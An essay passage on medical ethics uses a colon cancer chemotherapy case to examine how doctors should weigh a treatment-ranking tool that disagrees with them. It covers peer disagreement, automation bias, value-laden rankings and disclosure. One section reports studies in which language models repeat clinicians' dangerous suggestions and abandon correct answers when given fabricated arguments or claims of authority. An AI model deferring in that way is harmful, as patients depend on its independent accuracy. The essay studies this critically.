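Philosophers have written about what to believe when an epistemic peer disagrees with you. An epistemic peer on a question is someone who has the same evidence as you and is equally good at judging it. In a 2007 example from David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and they have been right equally often in the past. It seems that each should now regard the two answers as about equally likely, a position called the equal-weight view.

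Adam Elga gave a more general version in the same year. Before you work on a question, you can estimate how likely you are to be right if you and your adviser disagree. Elga thinks this estimate should be your confidence that you are right if you then do disagree. The formula calculates this probability, which is one half for peers. Elga's rule also covers advisers who are better or worse than you, so an oncologist with good figures for *t*, *d* and *q* could follow it without deciding whether software can be a peer.

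Thomas Kelly objected in 2005 that the equal weight view gives too little weight to the evidence. If one person has reasoned correctly and an equally able person has made a mistake, Kelly thinks the first needn't change their view just because the second disagrees. Defenders of equal weight reply that both people will believe they are the one who reasoned correctly. They allow someone to discount an opinion on grounds independent of the disputed reasoning. For example, if Christensen's friend had announced a share larger than the whole bill, there would be no need to take the answer seriously.

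On the equal-weight view, then, the woman's oncologist can't dismiss the tool simply because three months seems better. The oncologist could fairly doubt the tool if it had used the wrong number of affected lymph nodes. The tool's low forecast for her falls between these two cases. It isn't absurd, but it is far enough below the trial results to suggest a possible error, whichever course the oncologist prefers. On Kelly's view, the oncologist may also rely directly on the trial evidence, as long as they have read it correctly.

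Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, apply the equal-weight view to doctors. A doctor who gets a conflicting second opinion needs a justification for setting it aside, and normally the two doctors exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree to collect more evidence. Kempt and Nagel think an AI can't take part in this. It won't respond to the doctor's arguments, and a doctor who adjusted its settings until it agreed would no longer have an independent check. So a doctor who disagrees with the AI has to justify the decision without being able to confirm or rebut the AI's opinion.

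Kempt and Nagel propose bringing in another clinician only when the AI contradicts the initial diagnosis, which they call the "rule of disagreement". They defend it by analogy with a doctor who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think the doctor must not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. They seem right about responsibility, but the diagnosis would still be evidence, and ignoring it would be reckless if the colleague had usually been right when the two disagreed.

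Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement between a doctor and an AI needs justifying too. Two doctors can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and a doctor who can't follow the AI's reasoning can't tell whether it has confirmed their own conclusion. On Jongsma and Sand's view, every case would need another physician, and the AI would save no time. They see this as a possible reason to reject the rule.

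The last row of the table supports part of their objection. When errors are independent, a treatment that the tool and the doctor both recommend has a 96% chance of being right. When they disagree on only 10% of patients, that chance is 86%, hardly better than the tool's 85% on its own. But a hospital could find out which situation it is in without a second physician for every patient. It could have independent experts review a sample of cases where the tool and the doctor agreed and count how often both were wrong.

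A second oncologist won't be fully independent either. If the woman's oncologist consults a colleague who trained at the same hospital and read the same papers, both may make the same mistake, and their agreement will seem like stronger evidence against the tool than it is.

### Errors in common

Doctors and tools can make the same mistakes for many reasons. Developers often train tools on doctors' past decisions, both may draw on the same literature, and both use the same chart. If a pathology report gives the wrong number of affected lymph nodes, both recommendations will be based on that error.

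Some patients are also hard for anyone to diagnose. In the 2026 experiment *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors conducted some of their consultations alone while an AI ran in the background, hidden from them. The AI's suggestion was wrong in 47 of these consultations, and in 19 of the 47 (40.4%) the doctor made a matching error. Independent errors would be unlikely to match that often, because there are so many possible wrong diagnoses.

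When doctors could see the suggestions, they repeated the AI's error in 29 of 51 such consultations (56.9%). The difference could be due to chance, but other experiments have also found that wrong AI advice leads people to make more errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training could consult ChatGPT. Those who received answers with planted errors did significantly worse. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, volunteers sorted images of dark and light cells. On the images that a simulated AI got wrong, people with its advice erred 32% to 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people without it.

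Given these findings, it is important that the oncologist settle on a plan before looking at the tool's ranking. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, warn that doctors may be tempted to consult the machine first and then fit their own diagnosis to its output. They suggest building systems that respond only after the doctor has committed to an answer.

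With language models, the doctor can also influence the tool. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first analyzed the case alone. It then received the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, along with instructions to still do its own analysis.

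On average, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when the list came from an expert and contained it, and 5.4 points less often when the list omitted it. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. Many models also repeated dangerous suggestions from the misleading clinician. Of the suggestions that independent doctors had judged potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% and Gemini 3 Pro on its highest reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. Lopez and colleagues tried telling three models that the clinician was unsure, and this recovered much of the lost accuracy.

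The speaker's status also affects whether a model changes its answer. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave three models 308 exam-style cases along with an answer from a clinician. When Claude Sonnet 5 disagreed with that answer, it switched to it 3.5% of the time if a medical student had supposedly given it and 14.4% if a specialist had. A claim that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases raised the rate from 4.1% to 16.6%, although the model never saw those cases. When given a fabricated argument for a wrong answer, the models abandoned about 30% of their correct decisions. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 20 language models, which were misled more often by mistakes in realistic discharge notes than by mistakes in social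 media conversations.

Reading the doctor's opinion can make the tool more accurate, since a specialist is often right, but it makes the tool's answer less useful as a check on the doctor. Suppose the woman's hospital uses a language model that reads her notes, which include "plan: three months FOLFOX". If the model recommends three months, it may only be repeating the plan. If it recommends six, that is somewhat more informative, unless a junior doctor has also written "consider six" in the notes. The accuracies and the rate of disagreement also have to come from tests in which the tool saw the same kind of notes as it does in the clinic, because a model that scored 85% without seeing a doctor's opinion may be more or less accurate after reading one.

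### Would doctors notice that the tool was wrong?

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians could learn from experience how far to trust an AI tool. They recruited physicians online and asked them to treat 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

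The patients' labels had no bearing on their chances of recovery, with or without the drug. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
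|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug works equally for all** | | | |
| Share of patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% | – |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Drug works for nobody** | | | |
| Share of patients who got the drug | 78% | 37% | – |
| Average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to the patients whom the AI favoured and thought it worked better for them. In the second, they also judged a useless drug to be moderately effective. They treated most of the "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw many recoveries after treatment and had few untreated patients for comparison, which made the drug's true effect harder to see. In the first experiment, neither their attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought the system was significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

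Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have acted sensibly. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, hadn't been told whether the AI had been validated, and were trained to follow established classifications unless they had a strong reason not to. The experiments also lacked comparison groups that saw the same labels from another source or saw no labels, so they can't show how much of the effect was due to AI. Still, deference doesn't explain why physicians who had just seen 60 outcomes rated a useless drug well over 40.

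An oncologist would find it much harder to learn from outcomes than the physicians in the experiment, who saw each result within seconds. The woman's oncologist will wait three years to find out whether she relapses, may see only a few similar disagreements in that time, and will never see how she would have done under the other recommendation. An oncologist's experience that patients have done well with the tool, or without it, is therefore weak evidence about whether to follow it.

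### How good is the evidence behind the recommendation?

Somebody has to make the comparison more systematically. The kinds of evidence that developers offer differ greatly in how much they support following a tool against a doctor's judgement. From weakest to strongest, they are roughly these:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tool matches experts' past choices | It imitates experts well | Whether it is ever right when they are wrong, because every disagreement counts as its error |
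| Experts rate the cases of disagreement | Whose advice other experts prefer | Whether patients do better |
| Forecasts match outcomes in new patients | The forecasts are right on average for the treatments patients received | What another treatment would have done |
| In data from a randomised trial, patients whom the tool picks out benefit more from the treatment | Following this recommendation would have helped | How doctors and patients would use the tool in practice |
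| A trial randomly assigns patients to care with or without the tool | Using the tool improves outcomes | Which of its recommendations did the good |

Accurate forecasts give patients some reason to trust a tool's predictions, but they aren't yet evidence about how much a treatment helps. Suppose a tool correctly predicts that frail patients relapse more often. If frail patients also tended to stop chemotherapy early, the tool might wrongly attribute the fitter patients' better results to their longer course of treatment. Assigning patients to the shorter or longer course at random prevents this error. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a 2026 article on English law, argues that statistical superiority alone can't create a duty to adopt a tool.

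The ArteraAI prostate test is an opaque tool with evidence of the fourth kind. Men who have radiotherapy for prostate cancer that hasn't spread can also take hormone therapy, which suppresses testosterone. It helps some of them avoid metastases but can cause hot flushes, tiredness and loss of sex drive. In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt and colleagues (2023) trained the test's model to predict which men will benefit. No doctor could follow how the model turns the patterns in a biopsy image into a result.

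After finalizing the model, the researchers tested it on 1,594 men from the RTOG 9408 trial, whose data it hadn't learned from. The trial had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy alone or with four months of hormone therapy, and followed them for a median of 14.9 years. The model classified 543 men (34%) as likely to benefit from hormone therapy. The therapy cut the rate of distant metastases by about two-thirds in these men (hazard ratio 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.63), but made no clear difference to that rate in the other 1,051 (0.92, 0.59 to 1.43).

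Hormone therapy was assigned at random, so some of the men the model picked out didn't get it. Comparing them with those who did shows what happens when doctors follow the model's suggestion and when they don't. If a doctor planned radiotherapy alone and the test came back positive, the doctor couldn't explain the result, but could tell the patient that men with the same result had far fewer metastases when they took hormones. The patient could then weigh that benefit against the side effects.

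The evidence is limited in three ways. The interval for men with a negative result is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit from hormones, so the test supports adding them better than it supports leaving them out. Researchers ran the model on stored samples, and its results didn't affect anyone's treatment. The trial recruited patients between 1994 and 2001, when radiation doses were lower than they are now.

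The FDA's 2025 authorisation covers the software's forecasts of how the cancer will develop, which are separate from its predictions of who will benefit from hormone therapy. Artera offers the hormone-therapy prediction in the United States as a laboratory test, and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines many American oncologists follow, includes the test in its recommendations.

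Researchers could test the colon cancer tool in much the same way. They would run it on the records of the IDEA patients who took FOLFOX, provided its developers hadn't already used those records for training, and select everyone for whom it ranked six months first. The trials had randomly assigned some of these patients to six months and some to three. The researchers would need about 2,500 such patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in disease-free survival between the two groups, which is feasible because more than 7,000 IDEA patients took FOLFOX.

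The test would work even for the bare version, which gives no forecast. If the selected patients did no better with six months, the oncologist could disregard the ranking. If they did five points better, the oncologist would have good reason to reconsider the plan, and the woman would have a figure to weigh against the damage to her nerves.

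## Whose values decide which treatment the tool ranks first?

Suppose researchers ran that test and found that patients for whom the tool ranks six months first do gain five points of disease-free survival from the longer course. The woman's oncologist could then believe the forecast, but whether she should have six months of chemotherapy would also depend on how bad nerve damage is compared with a relapse. If the developers built the tool to rank courses by disease-free survival alone, they have answered that question for her by giving nerve damage no weight.

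### How values get into a ranking

Developers have to choose an outcome to rank by, and the choice can reverse the order. Among lower-risk patients in the IDEA trials, disease-free survival at three years was 0.2 percentage points higher with six months of treatment, while survival at five years was 0.7 points higher with three months. Across all risk groups, André and colleagues found that five-year survival was 0.4 points higher with six months. Differences this small may be due to chance, but a tool that must rank one course first will still do so.

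Developers could instead rank by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as one and a year with troublesome symptoms as less. In *SCOT*, a cost-effectiveness analysis of the trial of that name, three months came out 0.08 QALYs ahead overall but behind for patients on FOLFOX. Neither difference was statistically significant. QALYs at least give side effects some weight, but that weight doesn't come from this patient, who repairs clocks. The analysis used the EQ-5D-3L, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Analysts usually convert the answers into a score using the preferences of a sample of the general public.

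When the side effects are measured matters just as much. *Oxaliplatin-Induced Neuropathy in Colorectal Cancer* reports that in MOSAIC, the trial that helped to establish six months of FOLFOX, 44% of patients had grade 2 or 3 nerve damage at the end of treatment, 6% a year later and 4% after 18 months. A tool that counted nerve damage a year after treatment would therefore penalise the longer course much less than one that counted it at the last infusion. Other studies in the same review found more persistent damage. In an Australian one, 79% of patients still had some neuropathy after a median of 29 months. Researchers can't determine from these measurements how much a bad year should count if her hands later recover.

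The list of options also reflects values. It is common practice to stop oxaliplatin after three months and continue the fluorouracil, which might appeal to someone who wants a longer course but needs feeling in her fingers. The IDEA trials didn't test this, so a tool built only on their data couldn't forecast its results.

A tool trained on doctors' past decisions also learns which risks those doctors thought were worth taking. A tool trained on older records would therefore favour six months, the standard course before the IDEA results. One trained on newer records might too, because *The Association of Oxaliplatin-Containing Adjuvant Chemotherapy Duration with Overall and Cancer-Specific Mortality* mentions experts who recommend six months of FOLFOX for stage III patients generally and warn against adjusting the treatment to risk groups. If the oncologists at the woman's hospital had followed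 that advice, a tool trained on their records would rank six months first for her too. The ranking would then reflect those oncologists' opinion about other patients, and might not take into account anything unusual in her case.

### How much nerve damage is one relapse worth?

Among FOLFOX patients in the IDEA trials, 16.6% had nerve damage of grade 2 or worse with three months of treatment and 47.7% with six, a difference of about 31 cases per 100 patients. The tool's forecast for the woman implies five fewer relapses per 100 with six months, if "relapse" also covers the deaths and new bowel cancers that disease-free survival counts. That is about 6.2 extra cases of nerve damage for each relapse averted.

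More generally, let *r* be the number of relapses that the longer course averts per 100 patients, and *n* the number of extra cases of nerve damage it causes per 100. If the woman thinks one relapse is as bad as *k* cases of nerve damage, the longer course is better for her when *k* is greater than *n*/*r*. Because she would bear both risks herself, she can also be asked without any algebra whether she would accept an extra 31-in-100 chance of nerve damage for an extra 5-in-100 chance of being alive and free of cancer in three years.

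The threshold rises to 13 with the trials' average benefit for FOLFOX patients, which was 2.4 points. It is about 19 for lower-risk patients on FOLFOX, whose observed benefit was about 1.6 points. The threshold falls if she counts only the more serious or more lasting damage.

| Nerve damage counted | Extra cases per 100 patients | Per relapse averted, tool's forecast (5 points) | Per relapse averted, FOLFOX average (2.4 points) | Per relapse averted, lower-risk FOLFOX (1.6 points) |
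|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 2 or worse, around treatment | 31 | 6.2 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| Grade 3 or worse, around treatment | 13 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Lasting more than five years (Japanese trial) | 8 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

The last row is the least certain, because three-quarters of the Japanese patients took CAPOX. The last column is also uncertain, because the true benefit for lower-risk patients might be zero. If it is, the extra months of treatment wouldn't be justified, however much a patient feared relapse. *k* also changes from row to row, because a person who would accept ten temporary cases to avoid one relapse might accept only three permanent ones.

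This calculation can show whether the disagreement between the tool and the oncologist matters. Suppose the woman thinks a relapse is as bad as four cases of damage of grade 2 or worse. Three months is then better for her on all three estimates of the benefit. If she thinks a relapse is as bad as 25 cases, six months is better on all three. The tool's forecast could change her decision only if her answer is between about 6 and 19. An oncologist who asked her first might not need to work out where the extra points had come from.

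She can do all this without knowing how the tool arrived at 70% and 75%, as long as she has some reason to believe those figures. The bare version gives her no figures to calculate with.

Even a trial report can include a judgement of this kind. Iveson and colleagues advise against routine longer treatment even for high-risk patients on FOLFOX, although they estimate that treating 50 such people for six months instead of three would prevent one death. They weigh that benefit against at least 15 people left with long-lasting, clinically significant impairment. The figure of 15 seems to come from the rise in early nerve damage, much of which fades, so it is probably too high. Even if it is right, a patient could reasonably accept a 30% chance of lasting impairment for a 2% chance of avoiding death, and want the longer course without disputing any of the data.

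Patients can answer questions like these. Blinman and colleagues asked 160 SCOT participants in Australia and New Zealand how large a survival benefit would make another three months of chemotherapy worthwhile. The participants, who had experienced chemotherapy themselves, were asked at three and 18 months to consider hypothetical situations, such as an 85% chance of surviving five years with the shorter course. According to the medical news site the limbic, many would want a large benefit. All of them had agreed to have their treatment length assigned at random, so the sample may be missing patients who strongly preferred the shorter or longer course.

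A tool that gives only a recommendation must apply the same threshold to everyone. If its developers programmed it to recommend six months whenever the forecast gain exceeded two points, they would in effect be treating one relapse as equal to about 15 cases of nerve damage. In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (2022), the philosopher Jonathan Birch and his colleagues object to built-in thresholds for diagnosis. A lower diagnostic threshold catches more disease but gives more healthy people a false alarm. Patients differ in which error they would rather risk, so Birch and his colleagues want clinicians to find out what each patient values. The argument applies at least as well to chemotherapy, where the patient lives with the side effects of a cautious choice.

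### Watson for Oncology

Philosophers began arguing about values in rankings because of Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Watson took details such as age, cancer stage and test results from a patient's record and prompted the doctor to check them. It then sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival. Doctors could open the supporting studies and look up side effects, and hospitals could add local guidelines and drug availability.

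IBM advertised how often Watson agreed with doctors. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) discusses two early studies of this agreement. In the Indian study, which IBM helped to fund, Watson's recommendations matched local experts' choices in 81.0% of colon cancer cases. The Thai study, co-written by IBM employees, found 83% agreement across several cancers. Both studies counted a case as agreement if the experts' choice was anywhere in Watson's green or amber groups, so the figures are weak evidence of whether Watson ranked the same treatment first. Some of the Thai disagreements arose because local oncologists preferred guidelines from outside the United States, especially for stomach cancer. A Thai patient who saw her doctor's treatment marked amber might have mistaken a difference between national guidelines for a judgement about her tumour.

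In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson. The documents also showed that Watson had been trained on small numbers of hypothetical cases instead of real patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

### A new paternalism?

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues that tools like Watson could revive the paternalism of "doctor knows best" with a computer in the doctor's place. Watson applied the same values to every patient's ranking, without making doctors or patients aware that the ranking involved values. McDougall describes the built-in value as maximising lifespan. But disease-free survival isn't the same as lifespan, as the lower-risk IDEA figures show, so the ranking could mislead even a patient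 who only wanted to live as long as possible, which strengthens her criticism.

McDougall considers the reply that the doctor and patient can discuss the patient's values once they have the list. She thinks this comes too late, because the patient's values should determine the ranking, and a patient who can only react to a finished one has a smaller part in the decision. A tool that made a single recommendation, like the bare version in the running case, would worry her more. Her objection is partly a claim about psychology, and she doesn't show that seeing a ranked list changes what patients choose. Still, the woman would plausibly find it harder to argue for the second treatment on a ranked list than to choose between two unranked ones.

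McDougall proposes "value-flexible" design, in which tools can rank treatments differently for patients who want different things. In an older approach, value-sensitive design, engineers consider human values throughout their work, but McDougall thinks it has mostly dealt with values that a community shares. One of her precedents is an urban-planning simulation whose designers refused to favour any of the rival groups in advance and let each judge the plans by its own priorities. With a value-flexible version of the tool, the woman might enter how many cases of nerve damage she would accept to avoid one relapse. If she entered four, the tool would rank three months first, as her oncologist does, and there would be no disagreement to explain.

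In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci makes three objections to McDougall. The first is that Watson was machine learning and shouldn't be called AI, which has no bearing on whose values it used. The second is that her argument depends on one version of one product. The third is that machine learning is well placed to take account of patients' individual values, and certainly better placed than overworked oncologists. He hardly disagrees with McDougall on this last point, since she is asking someone to build a tool that does this.

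His third objection is better. Watson gave advice, and the doctor and patient still made the decision. Doctors have always steered patients by how they present the options, so it seems odd to worry about it only when software is involved. But the woman can tell her oncologist that her hands matter more than the oncologist assumed, and the oncologist can think again, which isn't possible with a ranking whose weights nobody in the room can see or change. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), McDougall answers that she never predicted disaster, and that such systems bring both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making.

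Di Nucci worries that if Watson included the patient's point of view in its calculations, as McDougall proposes, its advice might become opaque and no longer purely medical. The advice would be opaque if a tool blended the woman's fear of relapse with her forecasts into a single score, because her oncologist couldn't tell whether the fear or the forecasts had put six months first. Developers can avoid this by showing the forecasts separately and then showing how her answer turns them into a ranking. Ranking by disease-free survival isn't purely medical either, because it already assumes that disease-free survival matters more than nerve damage.

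Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest how researchers could test a tool's effect on autonomy. They use the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, roughly the ability to reach one's own decision, and practical autonomy, the ability to act on it. They think the way Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, and the way it produces its knowledge might affect practical autonomy. For instance, a red label beside "three months" might frighten the woman out of comparing the courses at all. If nobody had data on stopping oxaliplatin early, she might be unable to pursue the plan that suited her best, even if she had thought about it clearly.

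They propose testing for value-congruence, a measure from research on decision aids that compares what patients choose with what they have said they value. The woman's hospital could ask patients how much nerve damage they would accept, then show the tool's ranking to half of them, chosen at random. If patients who would accept little nerve damage chose six months more often when they saw the ranking than when they didn't, the ranking would be leading them to choose against their own values. The hospital would have to ask beforehand, because people may adjust their stated values to fit a choice they have already made.

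### Can software ask what matters to a patient?

Decision aids, which set out options and outcomes and help patients state their preferences, can already do part of what McDougall wants. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (2021) was an early trial of one that used AI. Jayakumar and colleagues randomly assigned 129 patients with knee osteoarthritis who were considering joint replacement to either the aid or educational material with usual care. The aid combined education, questions about preferences and a personalised forecast of surgical results. Patients who used it scored about 20 percentage points higher on a measure of decision quality, reported more shared decision-making and had slightly better knee function several months later.

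The trial was small and took place at a single orthopaedic practice. It also tested all the parts of the aid together, so the education and the questions might have helped just as much without the AI. Patients with bad knees also have an advantage over the woman with colon cancer, because they already know the symptoms they want to relieve. She has to weigh a possible relapse against numbness she hasn't felt yet.

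In a 2026 Los Angeles Times article, the physicians James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel claim that AI cannot address the question "What matters most to you?" Weinstein heads a health group at Microsoft, and Gurel researches AI and patients' decisions. They describe a retired teacher who arrived frightened because a symptom checker had favoured an invasive procedure for her heart rhythm. When they talked, it turned out that she mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit her grandchildren, so medication with monitoring suited her better.

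This symptom checker hadn't found out what she wanted, but that doesn't show that software can't. The knee aid collected patients' preferences, and any chatbot can ask what matters most and use the answer in its next reply. Weinstein and Gurel are more convincing when they say that today's AI is far worse at understanding what a patient is trying to protect than at predicting what usually works.

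A doctor may still be better than the tool at hearing the answer, as in some of the urgent care visits that Zeltzer and colleagues studied. When Weinstein and Gurel put the question to a friend who had conflicting advice about surgery, the friend paused for a long time. A doctor can wait through a pause like that, or notice that a patient who says she wants "everything" looks unhappy about it. But many doctors don't ask. McDougall cites research in which few health care providers consistently tried to involve patients, and fewer still adjusted care to what patients preferred. For patients whose doctors never raise the subject, even a clumsy question on a screen is an improvement.

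Weinstein and Gurel also advise patients to ask what happens if they wait. The woman would lose very little by waiting, because the first three months of FOLFOX are the same in both plans. She could begin the oncologist's course and decide at three months whether to continue, and SCOT randomised 159 of its patients at that point. By then she would know how she coped with the infusions and whether she could still pick up a small screw. Her oncologist would have to warn her that nerve damage often peaks several months after the last dose, so steady hands at three months are only partly reassuring. If the importance she places on her work had changed, someone would need to ask her about it again before rerunning the tool.

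## Must the doctor tell the patient that the AI disagreed?

The woman with colon cancer can consider the tool's ranking only if somebody tells her about it. Her oncologist could easily recommend three months of FOLFOX, describe six months as the alternative, and go through the figures for relapse and nerve damage without mentioning the software. The patient would still know as much about her options as most patients do.

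The oncologist might tell her that the hospital ran her records through a treatment recommendation tool, that the tool ranked six months first, and that nobody at the hospital knows why. Most of the literature is about whether patients should know that a tool was used, and much less of it is about disagreements. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020), one of the first detailed legal studies of the subject, does raise the question of disagreement on its opening page. Cohen imagines a doctor who recommends removing a man's prostate because of an AI system's analysis and never mentions the system. He asks whether the man's consent is informed, and whether a doctor who had overruled the system would have to say so.

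### Reasons to tell her

The simplest argument for disclosure is that the disagreement is material information. The woman would probably want to know if another oncologist had read her notes and favoured six months, and she might feel the same about a tool the hospital trusts enough to use. Justia Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) argues that patients should know how and why doctors reach their recommendations, and that working with an AI model is different from consulting a journal article. One difference is that the tool's ranking is about her, whereas an article is about patients in general.

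She might also be able to correct a mistake. If she hears that the tool gave her an unusually low forecast, she can ask which test results it used or get a second opinion. *Race in the Machine*, a law review article, argues that patients of colour have a particular claim to know about medical AI because it probably encodes centuries of unequal care. A patient who suspects that a tool's forecasts are wrong for people like her can challenge her own forecast only if she knows about it.

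Trust is another reason to tell the patient. DataEthics' *Do patients need to know when AI is part of their treatment* warns that a lack of openness about AI could make people distrust health care, and expresses hope that disclosure might also reduce misplaced distrust of reliable systems. The disagreement is also hard to keep secret, because many patients can read their records online. The woman would probably be more alarmed to read "AI ranking: six months" at home than to hear about it from her oncologist.

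*Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Glenning and Gualtieri, 2025) contains one of the few proposals that deal directly with disagreement. Glenning and Gualtieri suggest that when AI plays a significant part in a recommendation, the imaging report or visit summary could record what the AI did, how the clinician assessed it, whether the two differed, and why the clinician chose one course over the other. The proposal concerns radiology, but it suits the running case too. The oncologist can't explain the tool's ranking but can explain the plan for three months, so the oncologist and patient can still have a useful conversation about the disagreement.

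### Reasons not to tell everyone

Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that doctors have no general duty to disclose their use of AI. He limits the claim to software that informs a doctor's decision and doesn't keep learning once it is in use. He asks only whether staying silent is wrong, and leaves open whether telling the patient might be wise or kind.

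One of Hatherley's arguments comes from Cohen, who points out that a doctor's advice has many sources, including vague memories of lectures, what other doctors did during training, recent journal articles and the doctor's last 30 patients. No one expects doctors to list all these, and a patient would find it odd if they did. Hatherley adds that doctors don't warn patients about their own unconscious biases either, so a special duty to warn about biased software would be a double standard.

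Hatherley also doubts that patients' preferences can settle what is material. Some writers think the use of AI must be material if many patients would change their decision if they knew about it. Hatherley replies that in a homophobic society many patients might change their decision if they learned that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would still have no duty to tell them. This is a good reply to the claim that anything patients react to is material. It is a weaker argument against disclosing a disagreement, because the tool's ranking, unlike a doctor's sexuality, might be evidence about which treatment is better.

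The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. Patients could hardly use this right if nobody told them about the AI. Ploug and Holm base it on people's rational concerns about how AI may change society. Hatherley thinks such concerns aren't enough to establish a right, since patients also have rational concerns about managed care, the American system in which insurers control which treatments they pay for, yet have no right to refuse it. The right would also be impractical if hospitals had to keep a second set of scanners that didn't use AI.

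His most serious worry is that disclosure could protect everyone except the patient. If a tool performs badly in new hospitals, the hospital should test it, restrict it or stop using it. Telling patients about the risk and carrying on makes them responsible for a problem they can't assess. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) develops the same objection. Consent can make an otherwise forbidden act permissible, as it does with surgery, but the lawyer Kayte Spector-Bagdady and the philosopher London argue that it can't make up for a lack of evidence that a tool is safe, effective and fair. London's earlier defence of opaque tools, which compared them with aspirin, requires the same evidence.

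Spector-Bagdady and London also distinguish choices that belong to the patient from hospital practices that affect everyone. A patient can choose whether to answer a mental health chatbot's questions before her first therapy appointment. She usually can't opt out of software that scans every patient's record for signs of sepsis, just as she can't choose how the hospital sterilises its instruments. The woman's tool involves both kinds of decision. The hospital should decide whether to use it at all, and her permission wouldn't make a bad tool acceptable. The choice between three and six months is hers, and the tool's output may or may not help her make it.

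Whether the doctor must tell the patient depends largely on what the AI's output contains. If it is only a ranking of treatments that has never been tested against patients' outcomes, telling her about it mainly gives her something to worry about. An oncologist who left out such a ranking would withhold very little, as long as they described both treatments fairly and answered truthfully if she asked about AI.

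### Overriding the tool or following it

Hatherley's argument is strongest when the doctor has considered the tool's output and decided independently, and much weaker when the tool has changed the doctor's mind. Suppose the oncologist sees the ranking, loses confidence and tells the woman, "I recommend six months." She will assume that the oncologist has medical reasons for preferring six months in her case, when the main reason is that a program ranked it first. Leaving that out would mislead her even if every figure the oncologist gave her was correct.

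An oncologist who overrides the tool without telling the patient misleads her less, because the reasons given for three months are the real ones. But silence could still hide something important if the tool had a good record. Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues describe nearly this situation in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, a proposal written for Swiss doctors. They think patients needn't hear about most decision-support software, just as they needn't hear about most other hospital devices. One exception is when evidence shows that the AI is generally better at choosing treatments, its choice is significantly riskier, and the doctors disagree with it. Their example is a particularly dangerous chemotherapy. The doctors may then need the patient's consent to use AI, and they would clearly have to discuss its role with her.

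The woman's case meets the other conditions, but the exception doesn't quite apply because nobody has yet shown that her tool's recommendations are better than oncologists'. It would apply if researchers tested the ranking on the IDEA trial data and confirmed a gain of five percentage points.

Shaw and colleagues also call for consent when doctors don't fully understand why an AI system recommends something, though they consider such systems unlikely in health care at present. One of their examples is software that predicts from a normal heart tracing that a patient will develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The doctor has never seen the irregular rhythm and can't check the prediction, but acting on it could mean lifelong blood thinners and a higher risk of bleeding. They want explicit consent because the treatment would be based only on the prediction. The IDEA trials give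 some support to six months of FOLFOX, so that treatment doesn't have to be based on the tool alone.

The woman's priorities also matter. If she has said how much nerve damage she would accept to avoid a relapse, the oncologist may already know that the tool's forecast couldn't change her choice. The oncologist could still mention the forecast out of openness, but it wouldn't be material to her decision the way the nerve damage is.

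### What courts expect doctors to disclose

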